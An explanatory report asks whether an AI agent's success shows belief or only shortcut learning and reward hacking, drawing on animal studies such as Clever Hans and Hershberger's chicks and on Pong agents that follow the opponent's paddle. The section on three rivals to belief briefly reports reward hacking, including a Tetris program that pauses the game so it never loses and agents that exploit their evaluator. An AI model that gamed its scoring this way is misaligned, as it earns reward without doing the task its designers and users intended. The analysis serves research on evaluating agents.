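# Shortcut learning and reward hacking as rival explanations of competent action in AI agents

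## What an action must show before it counts as evidence of belief

Shortcut learning and reward hacking are two ways a system can succeed at a task without doing what its designers intended. In shortcut learning, the system relies on a feature that accompanied the right answer during training, such as the grass behind the cows in photographs. In reward hacking, it scores well without achieving the purpose of the task. Machine-learning researchers mostly treat the two as engineering faults, but they also bear on an older question from philosophy and the study of animal behavior, which is whether an agent's success shows that it believes something true about its surroundings and acts on that belief.

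### Agents, policies and evaluators

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its environment, acts on it and observes what follows. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which is broad enough to cover both a thermostat's rule and a chess program's. Most of the policies that researchers now argue about are encoded in neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers, and an engineer cannot simply read the rule off the numbers.

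Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the learning procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the formal aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This report uses "evaluator" for whatever produces the rewards, which may be a few lines of code, a suite of software tests, a grading program or a human judge.

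Language models now go through the same process. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes them as increasingly trained to act as agents, on rewards that are sparse and sometimes impossible to verify. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the model produces a whole sequence of text and an evaluator then gives it a single score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't reflect how the model produced the text, so if a sound method and a lucky trick earn the same score, training strengthens them equally.

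Methods also differ in what the agent learns. In model-free learning, it learns only which actions lead to reward. One common version estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the new situation, and the agent mostly takes whichever action has the highest estimate. It never predicts what the new situation will be. In model-based learning, the agent also learns what each action leads to and what reward comes with it, so it can predict the results of several courses of action and pick the best. Information that lets one predict what follows from each action in each state is called a world model. The two approaches are easily combined. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Dyna, an early system from 1991, as an influential model-based design. In such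 designs, the agent uses what it learns from the environment to improve both its policy and its model.

A warehouse robot might turn left at a junction to reach its charger in the left aisle. If staff move the charger to the right aisle in view of the robot's camera, a model-free robot will keep turning left until enough wasted trips lower its estimate of the value of turning left. A model-based robot that has registered the move can turn right the first time. Before the move, an observer would have seen no difference between the two robots.

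Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed action in animals and people. Drummond and Niv (2024) illustrate habit with someone who takes the wrong turn toward an old address, but they warn against thinking of habits as crude. Habits form because they lead to good outcomes, and they respond closely to local cues, so a habitual walker still turns left at the correct intersection. Smooth, well-timed, situation-sensitive behavior is therefore what one should expect from a habit in familiar surroundings. Habit corresponds only roughly to model-free learning, though. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this correspondence needs revision, partly because a habit need not represent expected reward.

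Engineers sometimes build beliefs into an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. A robot facing a door that looks like a dozen other doors needs something like this, because the right move depends on which door it is. When an agent has such a component, we can inspect it. But exact belief states usually take too much computation, so a common substitute is a network with a memory that summarizes the past in whatever form training produced. Whether anything in that summary counts as a belief is an open question, and behavior is the first evidence we have.

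### Belief, desire and behavior

People are strongly inclined to explain successful action by attributing belief, and this is reasonable. Suppose a dog digs at a certain spot and finds a bone. If the dog thought a bone was there and wanted it, that would explain both why it dug there and why it succeeded. An agent with true beliefs is more likely to keep getting what it wants than one that relies on luck. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), describes the underlying pattern as an animal doing what it thinks will produce what it wants.

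An action is evidence of a belief only if we assume a desire, and evidence of a desire only if we assume a belief. A man who walks past the refrigerator may think that it is empty, or he may have just eaten. An observer who is free to choose both the belief and the desire can explain any action in endless ways. Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), on the study of animal minds through behavior, calls this the "libertine procedure". For example, the observer could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or because it was hungry and thought the treetop was food.

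His remedy is to constrain both beliefs and desires. Beliefs must vary systematically with what the animal can sense. Desires must stay fixed or change only when something observable changes, such as when the animal has just gorged itself. Under those constraints, a belief paired with a desire yields predictions about the next occasion that can fail. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the same pairing into a criterion for experiments on single actions.

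Inferring a trained agent's beliefs from its actions also requires evidence of what it aims at, even though its designers wrote the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that a reward signal defines the goal of the agent. That fairly describes the problem the designers set, but whether the finished policy aims at the same thing in a new environment is a separate empirical question. Anyone who gets the aim wrong will probably get the belief wrong too. In what follows, belief-guided action means action that happens because the agent represents the world as being a certain way and uses that representation to get what it aims at, whatever that is.

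### Bennett's predator call

Bennett compares two explanations for why an animal gives a particular cry whenever its visual field shows clear sky with a black patch near the middle that fills at least one percent of the view. The animal may have a disposition, inborn or acquired, to make that noise in response to that visual stimulus. Or it may have the goal of keeping its group safe, and have called to warn the others because it thought it saw a predator.

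The observer starts by keeping the black patch and varying everything else. If the cry still comes, that supports the stimulus-response account. The observer then looks for other things that set off the cry. Suppose a certain rustling does, as do a certain scent, the sight of a companion bolting, and eventually dozens of other kinds of sensory input. A separate stimulus-response rule could be written for each, but dozens of unrelated rules with the same output make a poor explanation, so the observer has good reason to look for one account that covers them all.

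The search for what the occasions have in common can end in three ways. The observer may find nothing. The observer may find a single stimulus that was present every time but had been missed, such as a subtle smell or a high-pitched sound. In that case one stimulus-response rule covers every cry, and the cries are no evidence of a belief about predators. Or the occasions may share no sensory feature, and have in common only that each one gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby. The observer then cannot state what unites the occasions without using the proposition "there is a predator nearby". According to Bennett, this entitles the observer to use the same proposition in describing what the animal thinks.

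The occasions must share evidence of a predator, but they need not share an actual predator. A predator can affect the cry only if the animal somehow registers it, and animals make mistakes. A paper kite might set off the call as well as a hawk. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett insists that inputs form a single sensory kind if they strike the animal as alike, however varied they look to us. A human observer might find nothing in common among a set of occasions except signs that some other animal is frightened, while the animal being studied detects the same characteristic smell each time.

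The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this account, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no beliefs about catching them. Bennett accepts this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, and thinks few people will find that hard to accept. But if the creature makes its one movement in response to a wide variety of clues, he replies, it passes the test, because variety in the input is enough. His reply seems right, and the predator call is an example, since the cry is always the same but is given on many different grounds. Bennett also treats the matter as one of degree, and he requires that the unity support predictions. If we have watched an animal go after rabbits on many kinds of clue, we should have some reason to expect it to do so on a kind we haven't yet seen it use. A mere collection of separate rules would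 give us no reason to expect this.

Many students of animal behavior would settle these disputes with a rule, often credited to the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, against explaining behavior by a higher mental capacity if a lower one will do. In 1990 Bennett thought the study of animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing without this rule, but a year later he gave it a smaller role. He now argued that if two explanations predict different behavior, one should look for behavior that fits only one of them and let that settle the matter. Until then, the rule serves as advice about what to expect. It is generally good advice on this planet because most minds here are fairly simple, but it would be bad advice on a planet full of sophisticated ones. If two explanations predict exactly the same behavior, he prefers the less complex one unless something justifies the extra complexity,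 but this is a general point about theories and has little to do with minds.

### The shortcut as a hidden stimulus

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. In a standard test, developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test items are new to the system, but because both parts are sampled from the same source, any accidental regularity in the training data also appears in the test data. An out-of-distribution test instead uses items that differ systematically from the training data.

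In one toy example, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sort by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller than stars), or go by location. All three also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on more of them can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to go by location.

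This is the middle outcome of the search in the predator case, where a single stimulus turns up after all. A simpler feature was present in every picture, and a rule tied to that feature accounts for all the correct sorting that an observer had explained by saying "it can tell that this is a star". Geirhos and colleagues relay an animal case that fits even more closely. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of color, despite their poor color vision, were actually smelling the paint. They lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odor.

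A shortcut, in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, is a hidden stimulus that can fail to match the fact it stands in for, so by definition it fails somewhere. Other hidden stimuli may never fail. Suppose every predator gave off the same smell and nothing else did. An animal that called whenever it detected the smell would never be wrong, so there would be no failure by which to identify a shortcut. Yet the smell alone would account for all its calls, and a belief about predators would add nothing to the explanation. Even when a shortcut is found, it rules out only some conclusions about what a network represents. If a network identifies cows by detecting grass, its answers are not evidence that it has a belief about cows, but this leaves open whether it represents grass.

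Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's rule for machines, which is never to attribute to high-level abilities what shortcut learning can adequately explain. Their survey gave good grounds for suspicion. One program detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from others. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. But this evidence comes from systems built in 2020 or earlier. If Bennett is right that an economy rule like this is advice about what one is likely to find, then its value for machines depends on which kinds of machine exist, and has to be rechecked as they change.

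### What a win is worth

Success alone is weak evidence of belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent faces ten closed boxes, one of which holds a battery, visible through a small window. In every training room, a lamp shines above the right box. The agent may register where the battery is and go there to get it (the belief hypothesis), or it may go to the lamp (the cue hypothesis). If both hypotheses predict 95% success in the training rooms, success there doesn't favor either one.

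To update the odds between two hypotheses, one multiplies them by the ratio of the result's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. A success in a training room has a probability of 95% under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A failure has a probability of 5% under both, so it doesn't change them either. Someone who began at four to one in favor of belief is still at four to one after a thousand successes.

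Suppose the next trial takes place with the lamp off. The belief hypothesis now predicts 90% success, slightly lower because the room is darker, and the cue hypothesis predicts 10%, since the agent can only guess among ten boxes. If the agent fails once, that failure is nine times as likely under the cue hypothesis as under the belief hypothesis. The odds in favor of belief fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and its probability falls from 80% to about 31%. A second independent failure would lower it below 5%. A success on the first dark trial would instead have raised the odds to 36:1.

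A discriminating test is one in which rival explanations of the same success predict different behavior. One such trial can be stronger evidence than any number of ordinary successes. Suppose an agent chooses the correct box when a lamp is lit above it. It may know which box is correct, or it may only be following the lamp. Putting the lit lamp above the wrong box is a sharper test than turning the lamp off, because an agent that follows the lamp should then make one particular mistake, which is harder to put down to general confusion. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar tests for image classifiers, using pictures whose texture suggests one object and whose shape suggests another.

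The calculation covers only the hypotheses someone thought to include. If the battery hums, an agent that follows the hum will also do well in the dark, so its success supports the hum hypothesis as much as the belief hypothesis. Bennett describes a researcher who has found no simpler rival to a favored hypothesis and can only hope that no more ingenious colleague will find one. He advised asking whether any single sensory feature distinguishes the situations in which the behavior occurs. For the boxes, that means varying sound, smell and position as well as light, and seeing whether the agent still succeeds.

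### Three rivals to belief about the task

The lamp is a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the relevant fact during training but is not that fact and does not reliably depend on it. An evaluator can expose such a cue by changing the surroundings so that the cue and the fact no longer occur together. The agent then fails, and the evaluator records the failure.

Changing an agent's surroundings may not expose a flaw in its evaluator, because the faulty score may stay excellent everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. They class such reward hacking as a shortcut, which is true in a broad sense, but pausing the game did not involve misreading the screen. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem as a misspecified reward, which an agent can maximize without giving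 the user what the user wanted. Its example is a soccer player that earns points for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. To expose this kind of flaw, one has to check by some other means whether the task got done, or repair the evaluator and see what the agent does next. An agent that exploits its evaluator may even represent the evaluator accurately, in which case its success would be evidence of a belief about the test, not about the task.

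Imitation of human behavior is a rival explanation mainly for language models, which are first trained to predict text that people wrote. People mostly act on their beliefs, and their writing often describes what they do. A model that reproduces those patterns can take the step that a person with the right belief would take, even when the task offers no shortcut and the scoring has no fault. A system trained on human data can therefore show the human signs of a mental state whether or not it has that state, which philosophers call the gaming problem. Suppose a language agent in a simulated apartment looks for the keys in the drawer by the door and finds them. It may have registered that they were there, or it may have looked where keys usually are in stories. Putting the keys in the freezer while the agent has them in view, then watching where it looks first, would separate those two explanations.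 It would not separate belief from every kind of imitation, since people in stories also tend to look where they last saw a thing.

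## Clever Hans, chicks and pigeons: animal success that rested on a cue

Animals are simpler test cases than language models because their behavior cannot come from imitating human writing, though it can still depend on a hidden cue. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that many educated people in Berlin thought could do arithmetic.

### A horse that watched its questioner

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him much like a schoolchild. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and seemed to add and multiply, read numerals, spell, give the day of the week for a date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, found no trickery.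 The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst described the experiments in *Clever Hans* (1911).

Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. In the second kind, for example, someone held up a card so that only Hans could see the numeral, or two people each whispered a number in his ear and then asked for the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or mood.

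| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Picking out the placard with a given word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner did not know the answers. This at first looked like an exception, but the horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know the weekday for those four dates, which were all close to the day of the test. The keeper and the horse both failed on more remote dates.

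Hans was evidently getting the answer from a person, and Pfungst next tested which sense the horse was using. He fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimeters square and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans got 6% of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

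An earlier attempt at this test used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around the edge. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing anyone, and the case for a visual cue would have looked weak.

The cue was two small movements that questioners made without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he bent down to write a note, Hans tapped without being asked anything. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, Hans gave 20. Hans answered accurately with the questioner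 up to three and a half meters away, but lost all accuracy beyond four and a half. Von Osten, who asked the questions in most of these distance trials, thought they were tests of the horse's hearing.

The same movements explain details that spectators had taken as signs of thought. Sometimes Hans began an extra tap and then drew his foot back, as if correcting a mistake. This happened when the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, while the foot was already on its way down. Hans also tapped faster the farther forward the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned farther forward when the answer was a large number. Admirers thought the faster tapping for large numbers was intelligent.

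One kind of stimulus thus accounts for all the correct answers, so by Bennett's test we should not attribute beliefs about the sums to Hans. Each correct answer depended on the questioner's true belief about the sum. Hans may still have believed something simpler. The questioner gave him bread or carrot when he was right, so he may have thought that tapping until the questioner's head moved would get him a carrot. Or the sight of a person leaning forward may have set off the tapping because tapping had been rewarded before, without Hans thinking of carrots at all. Pfungst's experiments tested where the answers came from and don't distinguish between these two explanations. To do that, an experimenter has to change what the action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result.

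### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed what happened when chicks walked. He raised forty chicks in small cages that were dark except for five minutes in every hour, so they had little experience of seeing or walking. On their fourth day, after a night without food, they learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow runway. In the tests, each chick started some way from the cup. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction.

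The cup moved half as far as the chick did for twenty of the chicks, and twice as far for the other twenty. In each group, ten chicks saw only the cup move. The other ten stood inside a bottomless box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see moved.

Suppose the cup is a distance *d* ahead and the chick walks a distance *x* toward it. If the cup moves away half as far, the gap becomes *d* + *x*/2 − *x*, or *d* − *x*/2, and the chick reaches the cup after walking 2*d*. If the cup moves away twice as far, the gap becomes *d* + 2*x* − *x*, or *d* + *x*, so every step widens it. But if the chick walks *x* away from the cup, the cup follows by 2*x* and the gap shrinks to *d* − *x*. The chick would therefore meet the cup after retreating a distance *d*, which was 7.6 centimeters at the nearest starting point.

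Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, 94% of trials succeeded with the whole box moving and 99% with the cup moving alone. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, the figures were 22% and 35%. The best chick in each of these groups did worse than the worst chick in the matching half-speed group. In most of the failed trials, the chicks ran after the cup and drove it away from themselves, some running so fast that they slipped and fell.

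The half-speed groups coped in surroundings that were also strange, so the strangeness of a runway in which things move by themselves does not explain this result. On the last day Hershberger switched off the tracking device, and every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials. The chicks that had spent a hundred trials in the reversed runway immediately did better in a normal one, even though they had never walked in one before.

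Hershberger explained the results as a feedback loop, an idea he took from the theorist William Powers. A heating system compares a room's temperature with a set value and turns up the heat when the room is too cold. If someone wires it to a cooler by mistake, a cold room makes the system cool harder, and the error grows without limit. In Hershberger's view, a chick selects something it wants to get closer to, and its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. In normal surroundings this brings the chick to its food. Doubling the cup's movement makes the same loop increase the difference.

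Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson later concluded that the same chicks' approach did not rest on a belief that approaching would bring food. This conflicts with Hershberger's account less than it may seem to. He grants the chick an intention, since it aims at the cup, but holds that it cannot choose whatever movements the situation calls for. Neither reading gives the chick a representation of how walking changes its distance from the food. The feedback loop also explains why chicks without such a representation do so well in a farmyard.

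Some chicks did learn to reach the doubled cup. When only the cup moved, nearly every chick succeeded at some stage, even from the farthest starting point. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn around and eat. Later they got worse, turning toward the cup too early and then chasing it. They had been getting food by walking away from the cup, and a chick that understood this method would have had no obvious reason to give it up while it was working.

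The most successful chick in the moving box, No. 3, failed only 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up, sidestepped until the glitter tape was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup as the other chicks did. Hershberger thought it had learned a fixed routine of steps and used the tape as a sign to stop. That is plausible, but a chick that knew where sidestepping would take it might have moved in the same way, so the success rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

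### Pecking that cancels its own reward

Psychologists set an animal's response against its interests more formally with an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it does *not* make a particular response. The doubled cup is close to this, because approaching the cup keeps the chick from the food.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe how a pigeon responds to an omission rule. A small visual signal, such as a light, first comes regularly before food, and the pigeon begins to peck at it, although pecking does nothing to produce the food. The experimenter then cancels the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecks at the signal. At first the pigeon pecks on every trial and gets nothing, so the signal no longer predicts food and the pecking dies away. Food then follows the signal again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. The bird whose record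 they print went through two full cycles in forty trials, and they write that the cycle can often go on indefinitely.

If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecks bring food, it should have stopped for good once food arrived only on trials without pecks. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever has been rewarded without any belief about why, would also have learned to hold back, because holding back was rewarded. So neither a belief nor a habit built up by reward explains the pecking. The pairing of signal and food drives it, whatever the pecks bring about. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian, after Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food.

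Young chicks show that this kind of approach need not come from past success. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had never walked up to food or water and taken it. They then lit a key before each delivery and put the chicks on an omission schedule. The chicks still approached the key, and made feeding movements at it if it was paired with food and drinking movements if it was paired with water. They did not do so when it was paired with sand. The chicks had no experience from which to learn that pecking would get them fed, though an observer who saw one hurry over to a lit key and peck would naturally say that it thought so.

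### Two tests for belief and desire

Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complained that researchers who attribute minds to animals never said which behavior should *not* count as a sign of belief. The zoologist Donald Griffin, for instance, thought the flexibility of caddis fly larvae suggested intentional action. The larvae build cases out of cut pieces of leaf, and if someone cuts off the front of a finished case, the larva clips new pieces in shapes it did not use before and restores the pattern. But people also readily see intentions in films of moving triangles and circles, as Heyes pointed out, so the ease with which we describe an animal in terms of beliefs is weak evidence that it has them.

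In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed a criterion for when to explain an animal's action by mental states about the world. Experiments must show that the action rests on both a desire for some outcome and an instrumental belief, meaning a belief that the action causes that outcome. The two must also combine rationally, so that the animal acts because the action would get it what it wants. *GOALIATH* (2021), a paper on goal-directed behavior, restates these requirements as a belief criterion and a desire criterion, but says they involve more theory than a definition of a goal needs.

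To test for the desire, experimenters change the value of the outcome, a procedure psychologists call outcome devaluation. In a typical design, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the sugar unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it drinks some. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn anything new about pressing during the test. If it presses less than a rat that still likes sugar, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever gives sugar and that sugar is now bad. A rat pressing only from habit would keep pressing, since nothing has weakened the habit.

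A drop in pressing is not enough by itself. The sight of the lever might excite the rat because it goes with sugar, much as the light excites the pigeon, and might excite it less once the sugar has turned bad. Dickinson and Omar Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, therefore require that the change in value affect behavior through the link between action and outcome. An experimenter could test this by letting a rat push one lever to the left for sugar and to the right for food pellets, then spoiling only the sugar. The rat sees the same lever either way, so if it stops pushing left but keeps pushing right, the difference must come from what it learned about its own movements.

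The other way to test the belief is to change what the action leads to, as in Hershberger's experiment with chicks and the omission schedule for pigeons. An animal that acts on a belief about the effect of its action should change its behavior when the effect changes and it has had a chance to learn this. Failing this test is stronger evidence against the belief than passing is for it, because a habit will also change in time if the action is no longer rewarded. The criterion therefore also requires the change in value.

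### How the tests can miss a belief that is there

Both tests can lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that an animal lacks a belief or a desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of hungry rats that have learned to work for sucrose solution. If the rats have never had the solution while thirsty, making them thirsty instead of hungry changes their needs but not their desire for the solution, because they haven't learned what it is worth to them in that state. Their behavior therefore stays the same, and the experimenter may mistake it for habit. Dickinson and his colleague G. R. Dawson had found that the shift from hunger to thirst does change what rats do if they have previously had the sucrose solution and the food pellets while thirsty.

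Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes rats that Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained to press a lever for sugar solution and then made averse to it through illness. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it as eagerly as rats that still liked sugar. Once some sugar arrived, they avoided it and stopped pressing. An experimenter who looked only at the first few minutes would have called the pressing a habit. Butterfill concludes instead that the rats were acting to get something they still wanted, because they had not yet discovered that they no longer liked it.

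In this simplified form, the evidence for Butterfill's reading isn't decisive. A nasty taste straight after pressing might discourage the pressing directly, just as a shock would. The thirst experiments are stronger evidence because the rats could taste the solution while thirsty before the lever test. Their later behavior changed because of something they had learned about the solution.

Neither case rescues the pigeon, which encountered the result of not pecking again and again. It had every chance to learn.

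### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff attacked the criterion in 1995. Heyes and Dickinson report two general objections from them. The first was that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. If an animal fails a test for some belief, a defender can always say that it wanted something else or did not notice the change. The second was that the proposed methods paid too little attention to how animals evolved and how they live in nature.

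Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single experiment is final, and had offered the thirsty rats as an illustration. They claimed only that their tests were useful in practice. But they thought the greater danger was accepting explanations in terms of belief and desire too readily, because these are easy to come up with and hard to give up. People can be tempted to apply them even to a sunflower turning toward the light. They argued that nobody has reason to take such an explanation seriously as a claim about what goes on inside an animal unless someone specifies when it would be unacceptable.

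Allen and Bekoff also objected, more specifically, that Hershberger's chicks reached the doubled cup on about 30% of trials, which may have been often enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup brings food. People do keep using strategies that work three times in ten. Heyes and Dickinson replied that Allen and Bekoff had overlooked which trials succeed. On an omission schedule, the animal gets food when it holds back from approaching, and this success prompts it to approach again. I think their reply is strongest here, because the geometry of Hershberger's runway supports it. Apart from the occasional beakful snatched as the cup receded, a chick could reach the doubled cup only by moving away from it, so the 30% measured how often retreating worked.

 

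A further disagreement concerns mental states that do not lead to sensible action. Allen and Bekoff held that a response could fail the tests and still indicate a state with content, such as a predator's mental image of its prey or a bee's map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell such a state from one without content if it never guides behavior that makes sense given what it represents. Anyone who infers a map from a bee's behavior therefore has to say which behavior would count against it, though the question does not show that bees lack maps.

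In later work, Allen (2001, in *Intentionality*) argues that researchers should not fix a definition of mental content before they have compared many animals and machines. He points out that chemists studied gold by its density, color and hardness long before they understood atoms, and that a strict definition in those terms would have prejudged what gold was. This is a fair warning against treating the 1990 criterion as the meaning of "belief". It is a weaker objection to using the criterion as a test, since the chemists also needed ways to tell when a yellow lump was not gold.

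Heyes and Dickinson responded to the appeal to nature by arguing that evolution makes behavior without beliefs look rational in the conditions in which it evolved. Chicks that run toward food usually get it. Natural selection may have produced this fit between the behavior and the surroundings, in which case the fit is not evidence that the individual chick reasons. They concluded that the two explanations can be told apart only in conditions that differ from the natural ones.

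An animal with the belief must be able to cope with such a departure, or failure will show only that the experimenter has confused it. Hershberger's half-speed cup served as that check for the chicks, as did the trials in which Hans wore blinders but could see his questioner. Researchers who study game-playing programs guard against the problem in another way, by making an Atari game easier and seeing whether a trained player gets worse.

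## Pong players that follow the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one edge of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers usually report the agent's points minus its opponent's, so a result of 21 means that the agent won every point and −21 means that it lost every point. Learning programs have played the game well since 2013. They move the paddle to meet the ball so consistently that a viewer would probably say they know where the ball is.

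### Why the paddle works as well as the ball

In the Atari version of Pong that most researchers use, a simple built-in program controls the opponent's paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent act at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6%.

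An agent that learns only from points won and lost can learn to move its paddle to the height of the ball or to the height of the opponent's paddle. Both rules put its paddle in the right place, so they earn the same reward. The opponent's paddle may be easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen. The two heights differ when a shot beats the opponent, but by then the ball is heading away from the agent, which doesn't need to return it. Training therefore does very little to discourage following the opponent's paddle.

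Dillies, Blüml and colleagues point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) that an agent that moves according to the ball's position and velocity can return the ball however the opponent behaves. The opponent's height is useful only as long as its program keeps following the ball. This difference is easy to miss. COMET, their own tool for recovering a game's rules from the console's memory, produced the rule that the opponent's speed equals the ball's speed, which is false but simpler than the real rule and fits nearly every frame. They suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the opponent's speed changes directly.

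In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already suspected the paddle shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. They wrote their own version of Pong for a public exhibit. Agents that trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often reached 21 points. The same agents did no better than random play against a human, or against an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley guessed that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. They tripled the ball's diameter from two pixels to six, reasoning that agents might not need the paddle if the ball was easier to see. The resulting agent beat all their others and could compete with a human player.

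### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance from one to another, and uses those relations to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert the part that chooses the action into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the relations. When they examined a decision in Pong, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

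They then tested these agents, along with ordinary networks whose only input is the screen, in two altered games. In one, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. In the other, it stood still after each of its shots until the agent returned the ball. In the normal game, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the ordinary networks 16.4, against 14.6 for a human tester and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

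An agent that represented the ball's position and used the opponent's paddle as one of several clues to it should have fallen back on the ball itself once the paddle disappeared, just as a sailor who judges the wind from a flag can still feel the wind after losing sight of the flag. By Bennett's test, if a single visual feature accounts for all the successful returns, we don't need to mention a belief about the ball.

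Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new SCoBots, which averaged 17.5 points in the normal game. The new agents also played well with the opponent hidden, as expected, since hiding it did not change their input. The normal score is more informative because it shows that the ball's position was enough to play well and that the first agents did not need the opponent's paddle. The researchers got a similar result by leaving the opponent in and adding a reward for staying level with the ball.

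*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same problem in an agent that learns from a demonstrator. In Pong, the demonstrator keeps checking the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, but the learner sees recordings with parts of the screen masked. An algorithm designed to allow for this difference in what the two can see produced an agent that tracked the ball rather than the opponent.

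### What importance maps leave out

Researchers had studied Pong agents for years before this, and one of their main tools was the importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's preferences among actions changed. Blurring the ball, for example, makes its exact location uncertain. If the preferences hardly change, the map does not highlight the ball.

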